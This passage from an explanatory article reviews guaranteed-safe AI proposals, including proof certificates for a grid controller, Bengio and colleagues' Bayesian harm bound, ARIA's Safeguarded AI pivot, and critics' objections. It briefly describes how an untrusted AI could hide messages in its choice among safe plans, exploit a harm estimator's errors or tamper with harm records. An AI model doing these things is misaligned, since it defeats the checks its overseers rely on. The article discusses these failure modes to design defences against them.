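which is 24 megawatt-hours at the end of the hour. This calculation is the certificate. It covers every way in which demand and sunshine could vary within their ranges, and a separate program can check it before the gas plant receives the instruction. If the AI had proposed 30 megawatts, the battery could have fallen to 19 megawatt-hours, and the checker would have refused.

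The plan also has to leave a workable fallback in case the AI's next proposal fails. Suppose the fallback is to run the gas plant at 55 megawatts, which takes effect after 15 minutes. The battery could lose another 4 megawatt-hours in that time, which leaves exactly 20. After that, the plant and panels supply at least 64 megawatts, more than the highest demand, so the battery stops draining.

A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities and more complicated equations, but the example shows what a proof adds to testing. Dalrymple imagines an AI that passes its tests and then fails when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. A proof covers every combination of the quantities in the model, including those no tester thought of. It doesn't cover quantities the model leaves out, so a proof about the small grid above, which has no transformers, would not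 rule out this failure.

Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep checking that the real grid matches the model. If demand reached 61 megawatts, the certificate would no longer apply and the software should switch to the fallback. But the proof that the fallback works relies on the same model, and at 65 megawatts even the fallback could drain the battery.

### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least

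$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With one step a second and a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error at each step, the proof guarantees a chance of success of 99.6 per cent over an hour, 92 per cent over a day and practically zero over a year. The true chance may be much higher, since most modelling errors do no harm, but the proof can't show that.

Shorter plans make the proofs easier, but they don't solve this problem. Issuing a new certificate every hour, each with a 99.6 per cent chance of holding, leaves the same total risk over a year as one long certificate. The improvement has to come from a monitor that detects when the model is wrong and a fallback that still works. The value of $\varepsilon$ also has to come from observation, so the proof rests on a statistical assurance about the model. To support a value of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need three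 million independent steps without an error.

### Proofs for every machine

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a bolder proposal. AI would discover useful algorithms, but people would deploy them only as code that comes with a proof of its compliance, on secure hardware that runs nothing else. They expect that most of these deployed systems will not be neural networks. They think networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned, so other AI tools could extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code. Researchers have come close to doing this only for tiny models and single narrow tasks.

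Guaranteed-safe AI proposals would extend the same rule to physical devices. To stop a terrorist group from making and spreading a virus, for example, the AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting. An untrusted AI could write these proofs.

They base their case that this is the *only* path to controllable AI on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

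This is correct for a computer described exactly, but the proof may be far too long to find or store, so a failed search for one doesn't show a flaw. For a physical machine, if no proof exists, then the *model* allows a violation, but the real machine may not. Conversely, an AI may be able to do in reality what is provably impossible in the model, just as a Rowhammer attack changes memory that a correct kernel protects. Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this danger and call for hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys.

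### A bound on the probability of harm

Engineers may not know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with many competing theories, each weighted by its plausibility. When new data arrive, the theories that predicted them well gain weight. Before the AI acts, each theory implies a probability that the action will cause harm.

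Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of averaging these probabilities, because an average could hide a serious danger that only the true theory predicts. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. They then block the action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above a limit.

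Suppose four theories have weights of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1, 0.5, 20 and 90 per cent respectively. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule keeps the first three and drops the last. The bound is then 20 per cent, while the weighted average of all four is 3.6 per cent. A system with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

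The theorem behind this rule assumes that $\alpha < \delta P^*$, where $P^*$ is the weight the true theory had before any data arrived. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the rule never drops the true theory, so the bound is never below the true probability of harm, even if conditions change over time.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 theories, all equally plausible at the start. To apply the theorem with 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Values near zero made the system reject almost every action. With middling values, it did about as well as simple averaging. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing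 an explosion. The rule was useful mainly when $\alpha$ was above about 0.001, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The true theory was also on the list from the start, as the theorem requires. For the real world, nobody has a list of theories that is sure to contain a true one. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial theories, but finding them is an open problem, as is computing the weights. They expect to estimate the weights with a neural network, and they worry that the agent could learn to exploit the network's errors.

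The method lets developers avoid defining harm in equations, because the AI can learn theories of harm from data. But as long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so the AI can't learn from any amount of such data which of the two to avoid. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the rule keeps both theories, and an AI that treats tampering with the records as harmful could at least try to avoid the first instance.

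### Where the assumptions hold

All the proposals that use formal proofs assume that certificates are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support this assumption, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line proof checker whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Reading the specification and the world model is the laborious part. Bengio and colleagues' bound has no comparable certificate, because checking it requires estimating the theories' weights again.

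The proposals also don't involve verifying the AI that produces the plans. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states that they involve no guarantees about large models. A single plan is much easier to verify than a large language model, but it still has to be simple enough to analyse. Control tools have difficulty with some machines that have only four state variables.

An untrusted AI that is allowed to choose among safe plans could use its choice to send a hidden message. With 1,024 acceptable plans, each choice can carry ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only provide that solution or decline. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, and for these Ammann would limit how much information the choice can carry.

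The world model doesn't have to be precise, but whatever really happens must be among the things it allows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving the specification for every one of them, as the team that checked TCAS II did with pilots. But if the model allows too much, no useful plan can be proved safe. If a self-driving car's model allowed any pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, the car could never leave a kerb in town. Engineers have to make the set smaller, and each time they do, they rely on a claim about people that they can't prove.

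Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proven a limit on the error this simplification introduces, so the simulation could not support a guarantee without further work.

How well people can specify harm depends on the domain. Voltages, temperatures and distances have clear limits. Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts, since engineers can define a collision even though they can't define what it means for a camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly. But Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a household robot specified to ensure that "no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined. They also warn that an easily measured substitute for harm can stop tracking real harm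 once a capable AI optimises against it. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do, which excludes dangerous advice and deception.

Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when no proof arrives. Ammann suggests a setup like the car's monitor and braking fallback, with a verifier that checks only a couple of steps ahead. This suits grids and cars, because people already know conservative ways to run them. It doesn't suit irreversible actions, such as publishing a dangerous recipe, unless the check comes before the action.

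### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help build the world model, search for proofs and train a controller that is easy to verify. The programme was to end with a demonstration that the AI performed better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials.

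Dalrymple also had a political aim, which was to convince governments and companies that people could get the benefits of very capable AI through gatekeepers within 15 years, and earn more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value along the way. According to a simple game-theory model in the thesis, cooperating on such a path could then be rational for all of them.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the skills the programme had planned to fund now seemed likely to appear anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. ARIA decided to build better tools for leading models to use, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified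 firewall as a first demonstration.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications, though existing projects continued. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the call was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than open-ended chat. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but this proved wrong.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis, came out in May, after Ammann took over as director. It moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write models and proofs. It gives as a second reason for the change that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to verify security-critical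 components and teams to attack them.

The thesis still includes physical systems as a later step, and it does not say that they turned out to be too hard to model. The intended design has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the three together. But the change moves the first demonstrations to a domain where processor manuals and protocol standards supply much of the world model. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far, since AI companies' own models produced many of the large software proofs of October 2026.

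The physical projects are at an earlier stage. ARIA reports that one team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. This work contributes to the world model, which has to come before any certificate. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

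The most detailed criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, NASA engineers used formal tools on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software.

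Biology is even harder. Dickson holds that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. The best such simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require measurements of its starting condition that nobody can make.

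Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a safe limit, not a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would err on the side of safety, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies.

The reply removes the need for a whole-body simulation. But Dickson also mentions that somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells, which a test for viral entry would miss. Ammann's model makes conservative assumptions about one route to harm, and a guarantee would also need a reason to believe that the list of routes is complete. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

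*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) similarly objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in our bodies does.

Omohundro answered in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a proof. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This version is easy to specify, and engineers could prove the software part with existing methods. But it is much weaker, because the board has to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof shows only that the machine keeps to the board's list. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was understandable,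 because the 2023 paper refers to designs that are "provably safe for humans".

Even with this version, Dickson notes, a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but the buyer would then also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### The price of staying narrow

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools can replace general AI. He thinks people should use explicit software where it works as well as machine learning, but he expects that for many tasks it won't. He adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

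Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a great deal, including power grids, supply chains and secure software. Securing these would also limit the damage a hostile AI could do. Omohundro argues that the checks have to sit between the AI and the equipment, so that they apply to agents as well as tools. This works only for equipment whose owners install the checks.

In a comment on the same post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the proposals' feasibility, but about the dangers of general AI when they argue for their importance. He called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The first objection is fair, because a verified grid controller would be valuable but would not make a general assistant safe. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't solve all of AI risk. The "vaporware" charge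 is harder to assess because, as another commenter pointed out, the framework was less than a year old.

### What people mean by "guarantee"

Part of this dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson takes it to mean that a machine will not fail in the physical world, and correctly says that nobody has such a guarantee. Ammann means a statement proven about a model, and that statement may be probabilistic, such as "at most a 1 per cent chance that the temperature exceeds 15°C". Hatfield-Dodds remarks that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but in Ammann's sense the monitor is useful because it checks the proof's assumptions. Advocates have encouraged Dickson's stronger reading. Tegmark and Omohundro write of what is "provably physically impossible", though one supporter of the approach commented that "guaranteed" is a misnomer for something meant as one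 layer of protection among several.

The disagreements about facts would remain even if everyone used the word the same way. One is whether AI will make world models easier to build, as it has with proofs. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but that modelling and specification would stay difficult, and that major help against serious threats would arrive only with superintelligence. The software proofs of 2026 came earlier than that prediction suggests, at least for cybersecurity. They support the rest of the prediction, since people still had to review the definitions and the machine models.

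The other question is whether a model of a valuable physical system can be cautious enough to trust and still allow useful plans. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that it can "risible", while Ammann expects it to work for systems that are well understood by science and not chaotic. A year of operating a real grid controller would be good evidence either way, if its operators published the world model and recorded how often the grid left the model's ranges and how often the backup had to take over.
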